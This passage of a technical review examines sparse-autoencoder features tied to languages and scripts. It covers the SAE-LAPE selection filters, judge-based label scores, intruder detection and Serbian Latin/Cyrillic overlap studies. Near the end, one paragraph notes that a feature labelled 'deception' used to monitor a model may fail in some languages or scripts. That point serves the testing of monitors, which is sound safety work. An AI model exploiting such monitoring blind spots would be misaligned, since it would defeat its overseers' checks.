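Suppose a feature fires on 40% of the tokens in one language and 1% in each of two others. The normalised rates are 0.952, 0.024 and 0.024, and their entropy is about 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the three rates were equal, the entropy would be ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. Raising *e* to the entropy gives an effective number of languages, which is 1.25 in the first case and 3 in the second.

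Normalising the firing rates removes information about how often the feature fires. Rates of 0.0040, 0.0001 and 0.0001 have the same entropy of 0.22, and a feature that fires once on Korean and never again has an entropy of zero. The neuron version addresses this by requiring a minimum rate, set at the 95th percentile of all firing rates. That percentile is 0.505 for neurons in Llama 2 70B but 0.0007 for these SAE features, a minimum that would exclude almost nothing.

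Andrylie and colleagues therefore replaced it with two filters. In at least one language, a feature had to be active on more than 10 percent of the tokens and in at least 98 percent of the examples. They then assigned each remaining feature to every language in which its activation rate was at least half its highest rate, and called it language-specific if only one language qualified.

The paper states no cut-off for entropy, so these rules determine which features are selected. A feature with a rate of 0.40 in one language and 0.19 in each of the other fourteen would pass, although its entropy would be 2.68, just short of the maximum of 2.71 for fifteen languages. Most of the selected features have low entropy, but some come near this extreme. One "Turkish-specific" feature has an entropy of 2.10, as high as that of a feature firing equally in eight languages.

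The count also depends on the fraction, which is one half in the original rule. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses SAE-LAPE with a fraction of 0.8. A feature with rates of 0.40 and 0.30 in two languages is shared under the original rule, because 0.30 is more than half of 0.40. With a fraction of 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.32, so the same feature is specific to one language. Counts of language-specific features from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

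### 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B

The main model is Llama 3.2 1B, which officially supports English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Andrylie and colleagues added Bulgarian, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, which they judged that the model handles reasonably well, and Japanese, Korean and Chinese for variety. The SAEs come from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Each of the model's 16 layers has a TopK SAE for its MLP output, with 131,072 features, 32 of them active per token. The SAEs' training text was 74 percent English, 8 percent German, 7 percent Spanish, 7 percent French and 4 percent Italian, so the other ten languages can have appeared only in stray passages.

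The firing rates come from 1,000 to 3,000 examples per language, drawn from FLORES+, a later edition of the Flores parallel text, and from two collections of sentence pairs, PAWS-X and XNLI. Because the collections cover different languages, the Portuguese examples come only from FLORES+, the Japanese ones from FLORES+ and PAWS-X, and the Thai ones from FLORES+ and XNLI, which includes transcribed conversation. The examples are therefore only partly parallel, and some differences in firing rates could reflect the kind of text rather than the language.

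SAE-LAPE selected 540 of about 2.1 million features, most of them in the middle to late layers. Another 503 passed the two activity filters but belonged to several languages. Features shared by two to eight languages were also mostly in the middle to late layers, while those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early to middle layers. Related languages overlapped most. The Romance languages shared many features with each other, as did Russian and Bulgarian, and English shared the most with German.

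The features are spread unevenly across the languages. The paper lists 5 for Spanish, 11 for French, 13 for German, 18 for Italian, 22 for Korean, 24 for Chinese, 26 for Russian, 33 for Japanese and 37 for Vietnamese. This leaves 351 for the other six languages. English has few of these, so Portuguese, Hindi, Thai, Bulgarian and Turkish must average more than 60 each.

The five languages in the SAEs' training text thus have the fewest features. The filters probably explain this unexpected result. An SAE trained on a lot of English can learn thousands of narrow English features, each active on a small share of tokens, and the 10 percent filter removes nearly all of them. A language that is rare in the training text gets broad features that fire on almost any sentence, and these pass the filter. Andrylie and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for English. A high count may therefore indicate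 coarse coverage, so it isn't a good measure of how much of a language the dictionary represents.

### Label scores by language

GPT-4.1 wrote each label from the 40 extracts on which the feature was strongest. A judge model, which the paper doesn't name, then did the detection and fuzzing tests on 50 inactive extracts and 50 active ones drawn from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Guessing would therefore give an accuracy of 0.5. Median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, within the usual range for this pipeline.

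The averages differ widely between languages. In the table, precision is the share of judge-accepted extracts that were active, and recall is the share of active extracts that the judge accepted.

| Language | Detection accuracy | Detection precision | Detection recall | Fuzzing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Portuguese | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| French | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
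| Bulgarian | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Hindi | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Turkish | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Vietnamese | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Thai | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Italian | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Korean | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
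| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| English | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

In most languages, precision is high and recall is low. Andrylie and colleagues attribute this to the familiar problem of writing labels only from the extracts that activate a feature most strongly, when the test also includes extracts that activate it weakly. English is the exception because its labels are so general that the judge accepts too many extracts.

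They also found a moderate negative correlation between label scores and entropy, and concluded that more language-specific features are generally easier to interpret. The design of the test may explain part of this. Every selected feature is active in at least 98 percent of the examples in its language, so nearly all of the 50 inactive extracts must come from other languages. As with the "Japanese text about cooking" label, the judge can then succeed just by recognising the language, and this shortcut works best for features that fire in only one language. The test therefore provides little evidence about the finer claims in the labels, such as that a German feature marks verb-final clauses.

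### Labels that describe only the peaks

The paper prints the full record of several features, and some of its most striking examples have very low scores:

| Assigned language and layer | What the label describes | Detection accuracy | Detection recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, 10 | King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Thai, 5 | the word "Thailand" in many languages | 0.54 | 0.08 |
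| Portuguese, 7 | the word "Brazil" in many languages | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Hindi, 10 | Pakistan and the year 1947 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Vietnamese, 9 | Cambodian place names | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Thai, 12 | polite or tentative phrases in Japanese and Korean | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Japanese, 8 | Bulgarian relative pronouns and word parts | 0.73 | 0.48 |

Andrylie and colleagues cite the Korean, Thai, Portuguese and Hindi features in the first four rows as evidence that SAEs capture knowledge specific to each language. But the judge recognised only 2 of the 50 active extracts using the King Sejong label. The feature fires in 997 Korean examples from PAWS-X and 997 from FLORES+, and hardly any of these can be about a fifteenth-century king. The "Thailand" feature apparently fires on 82 percent of all Thai tokens. "Korean text" and "Thai text" would probably be better labels, with a note that the features activate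 most strongly on sentences, in any language, about Korea or Thailand.

This mismatch arises because SAE-LAPE selects a feature by how often it fires, however weakly, while GPT-4.1 labels it by where it fires most strongly. The Japanese feature in the last row is active in nearly every Japanese example, but all of its strongest printed examples are Bulgarian, as is the label. That label still scores 0.73, close to the median, presumably because many of the active extracts in the test were Bulgarian. A respectable detection score therefore doesn't guarantee that a label describes how the feature behaves in the language the method assigned it to.

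Parallel text makes the problem worse. If a sentence activates a feature strongly in all fifteen languages, its translations can take up fifteen of the forty places in the labeller's list, so three such sentences could fill it. For a second King Sejong feature, in layer 12, the eight strongest printed extracts are translations of two adjacent FLORES+ sentences. Including each sentence in only one language would give the labeller more varied evidence.

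The Japanese features give a more plausible picture when read as a group. According to the labels, features in the first layer respond to particular grammatical particles and basic kinds of word, those in layers 8 to 11 respond to phrases, and those in the last four layers respond to politeness markers, finer uses of particles, and legal or technical vocabulary. The tokens that the features promote partly support these labels. One feature in the last layer promotes しました, a polite past form of "do", and ください, "please". Another promotes words that open a sentence or clause, such as しかし, "however", and a third promotes pieces of loanwords in katakana, the script Japanese uses for foreign words. Other Japanese features promote mostly unrelated fragments of English, especially in earlier layers, where the calculation of promoted tokens leaves out the effects of all later layers.

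For English, Andrylie and colleagues describe one feature for conversational fragments and another for formal or factual writing. Both are active in at least 98 percent of the English examples from all three collections, so whether a feature fires cannot distinguish the two styles. How strongly it fires may distinguish them, but testing this would require comparing activation strengths on the two kinds of text.

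### Subtracting the features

To find out whether the model uses these features, Andrylie and colleagues changed all the features of a language at once, in every layer and on every token:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x+\alpha\, z^{\max} d$$

Here *d* is the feature's direction, $z^{\max}$ is its highest strength in the multilingual text, and α is a scaling factor, negative for suppression. Unlike ablation, suppression subtracts the same amount whether or not the feature is active. With α = −0.2, a feature whose maximum is 1.35 loses 0.27 on every token. Where its strength was zero, the edit moves the activation to −0.27 along *d*, although the feature itself never contributes a negative amount.

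At this setting, suppression mostly raised perplexity in the targeted language and had much less effect on the others. Suppressing language-specific neurons instead had weaker effects that were less confined to the targeted language. Selectivity varies by language, however. In one of the charts for other values of α, subtracting the Turkish features raises perplexity by around 1,000 on Turkish and by less than 10 on every other language. In the same chart, subtracting the Russian features raises it by 1.0 on Russian and 2.2 on Korean, about 5 percent of the normal value in both cases.

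Subtracting one language's features is less selective on a test of understanding, where it can also lower the score in another language. In XWinograd, the model chooses which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, so guessing gives about 50 percent. Llama 3.2 1B scores 81 percent in English, and subtracting the 11 French features leaves this unchanged. But subtracting the 24 Chinese features lowers the English score to 59 percent, the 26 Russian features to 58 percent and the 33 Japanese features to 52 percent.

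The damage grows with the number of features subtracted, so the edit may simply push the activations too far from their usual values. English perplexity barely rises at the same setting, which is harder to explain. Subtracting random directions of the same total length would show how much of the damage comes from the size of the edit. When Andrylie and colleagues restricted the subtraction to layers 3 to 13, scores changed little in any language.

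With positive α, the features can shift the output language, though not reliably. The researchers generated 100 texts from an empty prompt and counted a text as changed if it contained even one non-English morpheme. Without steering, all 100 were in English. Spanish features at α = 0.5 put some Spanish into 41 texts, and GPT-4.1 judged 34 of those coherent. Japanese features at α = 0.3 changed 10, of which 5 were coherent. Chinese features changed 29 texts at α = 0.3 and 66 at α = 0.4, but the coherent share of the changed texts fell from 69 to 59 percent.

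### Identifying the language of a text

The features can also be used to identify a text's language with no further training. The method counts how many times each language's features fire over all tokens and layers, then picks the language with the highest total. Andrylie and colleagues tested this on the fifteen languages in WiLI-2018, a standard test set for the task, and compared it with the same count over neurons and with fastText, a small text classifier widely used for this purpose.

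| Model | SAE features | Neurons | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.2% | 61.7% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% | 92.2% | 98.3% |

On Llama, the SAE features come close to fastText and are far ahead of neurons. On Gemma 2 9B, neurons do slightly better than SAE features, and the SAE classifier recognises none of the English texts. On Gemma 2 2B, it recognises 10 percent of them. Google trained the Gemma SAEs mainly on English, and English has the fewest selected features of the fifteen languages in these SAEs, as one would expect if the filters remove narrow features. The 9B classifier also labels more than twice as many texts Turkish as there are Turkish texts, so it probably labelled most of the English texts Turkish.

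The totals are raw counts, so they favor languages with many features, whatever the text. In Llama, Spanish has the fewest features of the nine languages with published lists, and the classifier misses 12 percent of Spanish texts, more than in any other language. It probably labeled some of these texts Portuguese, which has many more features. Dividing each total by its average on text known to be in that language would remove much of this bias.

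The classifier misclassified a German sentence about the chess player Olga Girya as Russian. The sentence contains her name in Cyrillic, but a Russian feature in layer 10 also fired on the pieces of her name in Latin letters, so it can't be detecting only the Cyrillic alphabet. The feature's label, "proper nouns, technical terms, and named entities", scores 0.51 on detection, which is about chance level.

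### What a score measures when the judge reads some languages badly

As in the Italian study, a low label score can come from the labeller or the judge instead of the features, so the low scores for Korean or Chinese don't show that the features in those languages are worse. Some printed extracts in Korean, Japanese and Chinese contain replacement symbols where Llama's tokenizer has split a character into bytes. If the labeller and the judge received the same damaged text, they had less readable text than in German. The low scores could also come from the model itself, which scores 34 percent on Chinese in XNLI, where guessing among three answers gives 33 percent.

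The differences in scores may have more to do with which features passed the filters and how general their labels are than with the judge's skill in each language, which can't be the main cause. If it were, English should have the highest scores, but it has the lowest for both detection and fuzzing. Italian, which large models generally handle well, has the same detection score as Korean. The averages are also uncertain for languages with few features, such as Spanish, whose average is based on five.

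Parallel text can isolate the effect of the judge's reading ability. The judge could take the detection test on Korean extracts from FLORES+ and then on the English versions of the same sentences, with the label and correct answers unchanged. A higher score on the English versions would mean the judge had trouble reading Korean. This would work for labels about subject matter, such as King Sejong, but not for labels about Korean verb endings, which disappear in translation. A person who reads Korean would have to check a sample of those labels.

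A judge may also score well without understanding the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most of the active extracts had the strongest token in the exact centre. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. The stored tests didn't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program code. There is little sign that the judges followed this cue, although only 16 items per judge could reveal it.

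The current version of delphi, the public code for the pipeline that Andrylie and colleagues used, has a related flaw: it always marks the same position in inactive fuzzing extracts. It is unclear whether their version did the same. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if the score beats every rule that ignores the label, and drops to the level of those rules or below when the labels are shuffled. For language-specific features, the most useful shuffle would swap labels between features of the same language. If a Thai feature scored almost as well with another Thai feature's label, the judge would have learned from the label only that the text should be Thai.

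### Scoring without labels

Paulo and Belrose, both at EleutherAI, tested a more direct approach that uses no labels, called intruder detection. A judge sees five extracts of 32 tokens each and has to pick the intruder. Four of the extracts activate the feature at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four extracts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. A judge guessing at random would be right 20 percent of the time.

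The two researchers themselves judged 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent when the active extracts came from the top tenth of the feature's range. One feature in seven scored below 30 percent. Across features, Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy correlated at 0.84 with theirs. The ordinary label scores, measured by F1 (which combines precision and recall), correlated less well with the human results, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Detection may therefore be a mediocre guide to whether people can see a pattern in the feature, even if it is a fairly steady score, as van der Ben and colleagues found.

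Paulo and Belrose report no results by language, so the agreement with human judges may not hold outside English. Their method removes errors by the labeller, but the judge still has to read the extracts, and the choice of judge made a large difference even in their own tests. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27 percent of the time, and its correlation with the human results was 0.64. They also tried a small embedding model in place of the judge, turning each text into a vector and checking whether the active extracts lie close together. This used much less compute, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48, and other languages would require an embedding model that represents them well.

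Intruder detection would also need different intruders for language-specific features, since a French extract among four Thai ones would be obvious. Drawing the intruder from Thai text would solve this for most features, but the ones SAE-LAPE selects are active in almost every Thai example, which leaves hardly any to use as intruders.

Another version of the task avoids the problem by using an intruder that activates the same feature at a different strength. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51 percent of the time when it came from the bottom tenth of activations and the other four extracts came from the top tenth, but did no better than chance when the four were weak. A test of the King Sejong feature would use four extracts that activate it strongly and one Korean sentence about something else that activates it weakly. If judges who read Korean could reliably pick out the weak one, that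 would show that the strongest extracts share a subject that the weaker ones lack.

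## Serbian in two scripts and romanized text

When a feature responds to a sentence but not to its translation, the cause could be the language, the wording or the script, because translation often changes all three. Serbian lets researchers change only the script. Serbs write their language in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other, so вода becomes *voda* ("water") and књига becomes *knjiga* ("book"). The words, their order and their meaning stay the same, but the model receives almost entirely different tokens.

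Converting Serbian from Latin to Cyrillic is slightly less reliable than the reverse. The Latin pair *nj* usually stands for the single letter њ, but in *injekcija* ("injection") it stands for two separate letters. Two 2026 studies by Sripad Karne avoid this problem by starting with Cyrillic text.

### The same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic

The first study, *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, March 2026), compared the features that a sentence activates in each script. It used five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and JumpReLU SAEs with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection. The text consisted of 30 sets of three short sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Each sentence appeared in English, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Google Translate produced the Serbian, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked it.

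At three or four layers of each model, Karne took the activation of the sentence's final token and listed the features with a strength above 0.1. This cut-off probably makes no difference, because a JumpReLU feature is either zero or above its own threshold. The lowest threshold Karne later reported, for one layer of the largest model, is about 200.

Jaccard similarity measures how much two such lists overlap. It divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one:

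$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If one sentence activates 40 features and another activates 50, with 30 in common, then 60 distinct features are active and the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. This is lower than the shared fraction of either list, which is 75 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second. When two lists are the same length, a similarity of *J* means that they share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their features, so a similarity of 0.58 corresponds to about 73 percent. The measure does not account for activation strength, so a feature that is ten times weaker in one script still counts as shared.

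The table gives the average similarity for each model. Where Karne reports two versions of a comparison, such as one for each script, the table shows their mean.

| Sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrase, same Serbian script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
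| Paraphrase, two scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated, same Serbian script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Unrelated, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Unrelated, Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Karne concludes that changing the script affects the features less than rewording the sentence does. The averages support this, but it holds only for the models with at least 4 billion parameters. In the smallest model, a sentence shares more features with a paraphrase in the same script than with the same sentence in the other script. In that model, the overlap between the two scripts (0.50) is barely higher than the overlap between unrelated sentences in the same script (0.48).

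In the largest model, the active features of two unrelated Serbian sentences overlap by 0.21 whether or not the sentences are in the same script. If many features were active on all Cyrillic text, two unrelated Cyrillic sentences would share them and overlap more than a mixed pair. The features that differ between the two versions of a sentence therefore seem to vary from sentence to sentence instead of marking the script. Serbian and English sentences overlap less, at 0.16, so some features appear to respond to Serbian in either script. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only 30 sentences and one token from each.

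Karne also considers whether the model memorized sentences that appear in both scripts. A sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other are unlikely to occur together in training text, yet they overlap by 0.47, well above the 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

### Script, language, wording and meaning

The second study, from June, is larger and has better text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses 300 sentences from FLORES+ and adds Russian, which shares most of the Cyrillic alphabet with Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and two native speakers of each language checked them, correcting 4 percent of the English, 9 percent of the Russian and 29 percent of the Serbian. The Serbian correction rate suggests that the unchecked machine translations in the March study also contained some awkward Serbian.

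The main model was again Gemma 3 27B, this time at every layer and with a smaller dictionary of 16,384 features. The average similarities over all layers were:

| What differs | Sentences compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
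| Everything, including meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Using a dictionary 16 times as wide lowered every score but did not change their order. Scores were also lower for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.48 for a change of script. The similarity of 0.73 is therefore specific to one model and one dictionary, and only comparisons within the same set-up are very informative.

The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that the English and Russian versions activate some of the same features because of their content. The gap is widest in the lower-middle layers, where the similarity for matching sentences peaks at 0.57. But an unrelated sentence differs in subject as well as in meaning. One of Karne's examples for the native speakers pairs a committee that voted to approve a budget with one that voted to reject it. If the English "approve" sentence overlapped as much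 with the Russian "reject" sentence as with the Russian "approve" sentence, the shared features would represent the subject and not the claim. Adding such pairs to the experiment would test this.

### How often a labelled feature fails to activate

Although many features are shared, any particular feature may still be unreliable in Serbian. Many researchers look up features on Neuronpedia, a public website that provides automatically written labels. Karne tested such labels at four layers of Gemma 3 27B, mostly ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

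For each sentence, Karne selected the features that were active on the final token of both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Karne then used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to keep only the labels that described subject matter. This removed a third of the labels, mostly ones describing spelling, formatting or particular tokens. Each remaining pair of a feature and a sentence became one test case. A test case counted as a miss if the feature was inactive on the final token of another version of the sentence, and the miss rate is the share of test cases with a miss.

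One feature with the label "Olympic athletes", for example, was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The miss rates were:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
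| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

Karne reports that features miss the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English. That figure is from layer 53, where the miss rate averages 30.1 percent across the two Serbian scripts, about twice the Russian rate. At layer 16, the Serbian rate is only 1.4 times the English rate.

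English and Russian also have an advantage because Karne chose features that were active in those two languages. A feature that was active in English and Serbian but not in Russian was excluded. Karne acknowledges that the measured gap between Serbian and the other languages is therefore an upper limit. Repeating the selection with English and Serbian, then testing Russian, would show how much of the gap the selection creates.

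The selection doesn't bias the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, because it used neither of them. The difference at layer 16 could be due to chance, but the differences at the three deeper layers are statistically reliable. Labels by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave almost the same ratios. Cyrillic did worse in every subject category, from travel to politics. Smaller models have the same problem, and it is more severe in Gemma 3 1B, where the miss rate at layer 22 was 5.9 percent for English paraphrases and 53.8 percent for Serbian.

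Some of the increase with depth may come from the features becoming more selective. At layer 16, the tested features were also active on about 22 percent of unrelated English sentences, so they could often avoid a miss without responding to the concept. At layer 53, they were active on only about 5 percent. Selectivity can't fully explain the increase, because the miss rate for English fell over the same layers.

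A miss can also result from a small change in a feature's strength. At layer 31, 11.6 percent of active features were within 10 percent of their thresholds, so a drop of about 9 percent in every feature's strength would switch all of those features off. Karne's measure treats a feature that falls slightly below its threshold in Cyrillic the same as one that doesn't respond at all. Comparing average strengths in the two scripts would distinguish these cases.

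### What a miss says about a label

The label determines which features enter the test but doesn't otherwise affect the miss rate. When Karne left out this filter, the ratios between the scripts hardly changed. The test measures whether a feature behaves consistently across versions of a sentence, and it tests the label only if the labelled concept is present.

Karne checked this by hand for 60 misses. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92 percent of cases, but the concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58 percent. For example, one feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiating with prisoners. The feature was inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version, which is consistent with its label, so the label failed on the English and Russian versions instead. Calculating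 a true failure rate for the labels would also require checking how often the concept was present in the cases that were not misses.

Looking only at the final token creates a further complication, because a label such as "airport" normally describes the text that activates a feature anywhere in a sentence. One of Karne's examples is an English sentence about Timbuktu that ends by saying it has an airport. In Serbian, a feature might be active on the word for "airport" but no longer on the full stop after it, which would count as a miss. Serbian Latin and Cyrillic have the same word order, so this affects the comparison between the two scripts much less than the comparison with English.

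Karne attributes the pattern of misses to the amount of training text. English is the main language of 40 to 45 percent of pages in recent versions of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, compared with 6 to 7 percent for Russian and under 0.3 percent for Serbian. The June paper also cites an estimate that Serbian text is about 70 percent Latin and 30 percent Cyrillic, whereas the March paper assumed nearly equal use.

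The number of tokens per word predicts the same order, however:

| | English | Russian | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 10.1% | 15.3% | 22.2% | 26.1% |
| Tokens per word | 1.24 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.26 |

Comparing four versions of the same sentences can't show whether the model was trained on too little Serbian Cyrillic or combines the fragments of its words poorly. Rarity probably underlies both explanations, because a tokenizer splits rare kinds of text into more pieces.

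### Romanized text and native script

The Serbian results seem to contradict *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, from April 2026. In that paper, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues used a standard software library to convert FLORES+ sentences in nine languages, including Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean, into Latin letters, once with accents and other marks and once without. They studied Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

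SAE-LAPE, the entropy-based method of Andrylie and colleagues, was used to select language-associated features separately for native and romanized text. The two selections overlapped little, with a Jaccard similarity usually below 0.3. Romanized text also shared almost none of these features with English, so the model wasn't just treating anything in Latin letters as English. Even removing the accents from romanized text changed most of the selection.

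Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. In Llama 3.2 1B, languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, often kept a similarity above 0.7. Verma and colleagues conclude that these features mainly represent a text's visible form, and that models process different scripts in "disjoint subspaces". Karne's results suggest the opposite, at least for Serbian.

### Why the two results differ

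Karne's explanation is that romanized text is largely artificial. Serbs write in both scripts, but a model's training data rarely contains Hindi or Russian in the spelling that a conversion program produces. Romanization can also lose information. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) notes that several native symbols may become the same Latin letters. In Chinese, 妈 ("mother") and 马 ("horse") are romanized as *mā* and *mǎ*, but both become *ma* without the tone marks. The meaning is then ambiguous, whereas Serbian text keeps its meaning in either script.

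Verma and colleagues tried to rule out unfamiliarity by having the models translate both kinds of text into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures how similar a translation is to a reference. For Llama 3 8B, romanization lowered the score only from 0.75 to 0.67 for Russian, but from 0.72 to 0.42 for Hindi and from 0.67 to 0.14 for Japanese. The model understands romanized Russian fairly well, and Verma and colleagues report that the separation persists even for Russian. The Japanese scores, however, suggest that the model can hardly read romanized Japanese.

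*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) studies Hindi and Arabic in the Latin spellings that people commonly use. It analyzes whole activations, averaged over each sentence, instead of SAE features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the native and romanized versions became less similar with depth, and a simple classifier could distinguish them almost perfectly only in the later layers. Its near-chance accuracy in the early layers is odd, because the two scripts have different tokens from the start. Still, the late separation agrees with Karne's June study, in which the overlap between Serbian scripts stays high until a sharp drop near the output.

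Gurgurov and colleagues also found that adding one direction per layer could switch the model's answers from Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, to Latin letters while largely preserving their meaning. A direction computed from Hindi and Arabic had the same effect in most of the other non-Latin scripts they tried, including Cyrillic and Greek. This is consistent with a model that represents much of the content in the same way across scripts and adds information about the script. Such a model could have many features shared between scripts and some that depend on spelling.

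Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only those that distinguish one or a few languages from the rest. This difference alone could explain why their results disagree, even if Serbian and Hindi behave the same way. Suppose a Hindi text activates 100 features, of which 80 represent content and also respond to many other languages, and 20 respond only to Devanagari. The romanized version activates the same 80 and another 20 of its own. The similarity is 80/120, or 0.67, if all active features are counted, and zero if the 80 shared features are excluded.

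The low overlap is still informative, because a feature for Hindi however it is written could have appeared in both selections, and Verma and colleagues found few such features. But the low overlap can't show that the model processes the content of the two versions separately, because the selection excludes the features most likely to represent that content.

Tokenization may add to the difference. If the romanized text takes more tokens, a feature that activates the same number of times has a lower firing rate and can fail SAE-LAPE's 10 percent filter. Verma and colleagues answer the general objection by noting that the separation continues into the middle layers, well past the input. This doesn't address the filter's effect, because the filter is applied at every layer.

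Karne's measure avoids the filter by using one token per sentence. In the June study, the extra tokens in the Cyrillic version explained only about 3 percent of the variation in overlap between sentences, so token count is an unlikely cause of the Serbian results. The study can't rule out an effect from how words are split, because nearly every sentence was split differently in the two scripts.

Another difference between the studies is that Karne used only the final token of each sentence, while Verma and colleagues included tokens within words. The final token is usually a full stop, which is the same token in Latin and Cyrillic text. Activations at that point may also summarise the whole sentence, while those within a word must carry information for predicting the next letters in the right script. If so, script-specific features would be more active within words. The shared full stop can't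 explain why matching sentences overlap more than unrelated ones, since unrelated sentences have it too. When Karne averaged over all tokens instead, the four comparisons kept their order but were no longer cleanly separated from the unrelated pairs.

The difference in how the methods select features seems the most important of these explanations, because it would produce high and low overlaps even within a single model. Applying both methods to the same text would test this. SAE-LAPE could select features separately for Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic, and Karne's measure could compare native and romanized Russian. If feature selection matters most, the first test should give a low overlap and the second a high one. If familiar spelling matters most, the results should be reversed.

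### Why shared features don't validate a label

High overlap and frequent misses can easily occur together. A similarity of 0.73 between two lists of equal length leaves about 16 percent of each list without a match, and the mismatches may be concentrated in the features a user cares about. Overlap also does not measure whether the labels are right. A feature that is active on every Serbian sentence in both scripts overlaps perfectly, even if its label is "Olympic athletes". Conversely, a model could have separate airport features for Latin and Cyrillic text, each with an accurate label that mentions the script, and the two would not overlap at all.

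The distinction matters most when someone uses a feature to monitor a model. Karne gives the example of a feature labelled "deception" that might work well in English, less well in Russian and worse still in Serbian Cyrillic, though the label would not show this. Before relying on such a feature, the user would have to test it on examples of deception in each language and script, and on harmless text in the same script, checking every token, not only the last. Karne suggests that labelling systems could also take their examples from several languages, or flag features that behave inconsistently on translations, but has not yet tested either remedy.

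## Paired sentences that test for one chosen concept

To find a feature for a particular concept, researchers can write pairs of sentences that differ only in that concept instead of searching a dictionary by label. They look for features that respond to one sentence of each pair but not the other, then strengthen or remove those features to see whether the model's output changes accordingly.

Linguists call two sentences that differ in only one respect a minimal pair. For example, the model should continue "The parent near the cars" with "was" and "The parents near the cars" with "were". A feature for any plural noun is active on both because of "cars", so a feature active only on the second is more likely to represent a plural subject. Both sentences are in the same language, so recognising the language doesn't help to tell them apart, as it could in the detection tests on fifteen languages.

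*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses pairs of contrasting stories to score whole SAE dictionaries without a judge model. Its results have a rank correlation of over 0.7 with those of SAEBench.

### Probes for number, gender and tense

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model has one feature for the plural across many languages or a separate one for each. They studied Llama 3 8B, an English-first model, and Aya 23 8B, a model trained for 23 languages.

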